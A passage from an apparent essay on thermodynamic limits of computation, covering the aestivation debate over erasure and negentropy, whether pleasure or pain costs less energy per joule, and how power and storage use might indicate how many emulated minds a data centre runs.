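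| Temperature | Power and duration | Erasures | Subjective years, erasing at every gate | Subjective years, erasing only memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W for 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 8 × 10⁶⁴ | 4 × 10⁸² |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 3 × 10⁶⁷ | 2 × 10⁸⁵ |
| Near 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10⁻⁷⁵ W, with a pause of 10¹⁷ years after each erasure | 10¹¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁸⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

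Sandberg and colleagues report 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first case, but the power, duration and temperature they give imply 2.5 × 10⁹⁰. They regard the second case as more realistic than the third. They also mention that protons may decay after about 10³⁴ years, which is far shorter than the second case would last. The last column is an upper bound built on another upper bound, because it ignores the energy that the reversible operations use.

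Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait yet. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information at any temperature. To find out where the two sides disagree, they built a model with four parts:

- a memory tape that gradually fills with random bits
- a store of energy that can do work but cannot absorb entropy
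- an endless heat bath that gets colder over time, like the background radiation
- a machine that uses the stored energy to move entropy from the tape into the bath

In this model, waiting helps because the bath is the only place to put the entropy, and it accepts more entropy per joule when it is cold. Bennett and colleagues dispute that the bath is the only place. Real stores of energy, such as stars and planets, are far from equilibrium and can absorb a great deal of entropy themselves.

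Suppose a civilisation has two blocks of material, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and each takes 1,000 J to warm by one degree. A heat engine can run on the temperature difference and power an eraser that puts its waste heat into the cooler block. By the time both blocks reach 250 K, the eraser can have erased about 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't affect this number, so the civilisation loses nothing by erasing the bits today.

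Waiting becomes worthwhile only when no such differences remain. Suppose that everything the civilisation owns has settled at 3 K, the same temperature as the sky, and that the sky later cools to 0.03 K. The civilisation can then run an engine between its warm matter and the cold sky. For a block of the same material, Bennett and colleagues' formula gives:

| When the civilisation uses the difference | Bits erased |
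|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 9.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Twice, after each tenfold drop in temperature | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Ten times, after equal proportional drops | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Continuously | Almost none |

The impatient strategies do badly because they let the block cool along with the sky, so the difference never becomes large.

Even then, a civilisation with access to more matter need not wait. It could build an insulated box, trap some of the background radiation inside and store entropy there. Because the radiation stays under its control, the civilisation can later reverse the transfer. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the differences within it.

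Their argument is convincing about the present, when stars are shining and most matter is far from equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the eventual total is small. In their own model, a patient civilisation at the end of this process would still gain in proportion to how cold the sky became. They doubt whether this gain would exist in a realistic universe, where there may be too few photons to carry the heat away.

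Bennett and colleagues also criticise Sandberg and colleagues for treating error correction as the only source of entropy. Driving a reversible computer forwards creates entropy too, so if errors occur at a steady rate, the machine has a best speed. A civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible would therefore keep working at that speed rather than save all its computing for a brief burst at the end.

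### Pleasure and pain per joule

A limit on total experience applies to pleasure as well as pain, but a joule might produce more of one than the other. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman imagined hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per joule, called hedonium, and hardware that does the same for pain, called dolorium. H is the number of units of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and D is the number of units of pain that dolorium produces per joule.

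By default, Shulman expected H to equal D, by symmetry. In human life, though, the worst pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's explanation was that an animal loses all its future offspring if it suffers a deadly injury but gains few from a single act of sex, so natural selection made injury hurt more than sex pleases. Designers of artificial minds would not have to copy this pattern and could create much more intense pleasures.

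Knutsson (2017) replied that the question is too unclear to answer, because nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compared it to asking whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in feeling that a person can notice, but this is hard to apply to a fish, let alone to hardware that nobody has designed. A machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible also might not seem to suffer very badly.

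Even if H and D were equal, important differences could remain. Knutsson points out that efficiency differs from intensity, since the most efficient machine might produce many mild pains. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, which might be fewer for pain.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding questions the symmetry between pleasure and pain. On some accounts, the best possible experience is one with nothing wrong in it, so pleasure has no scale that could match the scale of pain. Vinding adds that competition may continue to favour intense suffering as a motive in future beings, as it did in the past. Shulman's evolutionary point weakens the inference from human feelings to all possible minds. This removes a reason to expect pleasure and pain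 to differ, but doesn't give a reason to expect them to be equal.

A further problem is that H and D are supposed to be maximums, but the number of operations a reversible machine gets from a joule depends on its speed. Running it half as fast roughly doubles that number, until upkeep accounts for most of the energy used. If engineers could keep reducing upkeep, neither maximum would exist, and it would make no sense to ask whether H and D were equal.

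Fixing the amount of hardware and the time available makes the comparison meaningful again, but the answer may then depend on something other than energy. Suppose that a pleasant program and a painful one use the same energy at full speed, and so are equally efficient per joule at that speed, but the pleasant one needs four times as much hardware. If each runs at its cheapest speed, the pleasant one costs twice as much per subjective year, because cost grows with the square root of the hardware needed. A program that forms many new memories could likewise be efficient per joule of computing but inefficient per erased bit.

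### Cheaper minds and what power use reveals

If running a mind for a subjective year takes half as much energy, the same energy supply can support twice as many years, whether the minds are happy or in agony. The effect on total suffering depends on what people choose to run and on how well they can tell whether a program suffers.

The enormous totals in the aestivation debate are upper limits, not predictions. A limit of 10⁶⁷ subjective years is compatible with a future that contains no digital minds. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more computing, which would give civilisations a reason to approach the limit. This is a claim about motives, so it needs different evidence from a calculation about heat. A forecast of suffering would also need estimates of how many minds their owners will run, for how long, and in what conditions.

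Finite energy can still set a limit low enough to matter. With today's chips, a 100-megawatt data centre has enough power for the arithmetic of at most 160,000 reference emulations running at human speed. If a site is known to use ordinary hardware, its electricity use could therefore rule out a population of billions.

Reversible hardware would make it much harder to infer how many minds a site contains from its power use. At the Landauer limit, 100 megawatts would be enough for about 34 billion reference emulations, and a further thousandfold saving would raise that to about 34 trillion. A site could contain many minds while using very little power, or none while using a great deal.

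Memory might be a better guide, because each emulation needs somewhere to keep its state. At two petabytes each, a site with 2,000 petabytes of storage could hold about 1,000 different brains, however little energy it used. But an inspector who knew only the amount of storage could not tell how fast the minds were running, or whether they were running at all. Copies of the same mind could also share most of their data, so the site might hold more than 1,000 minds.
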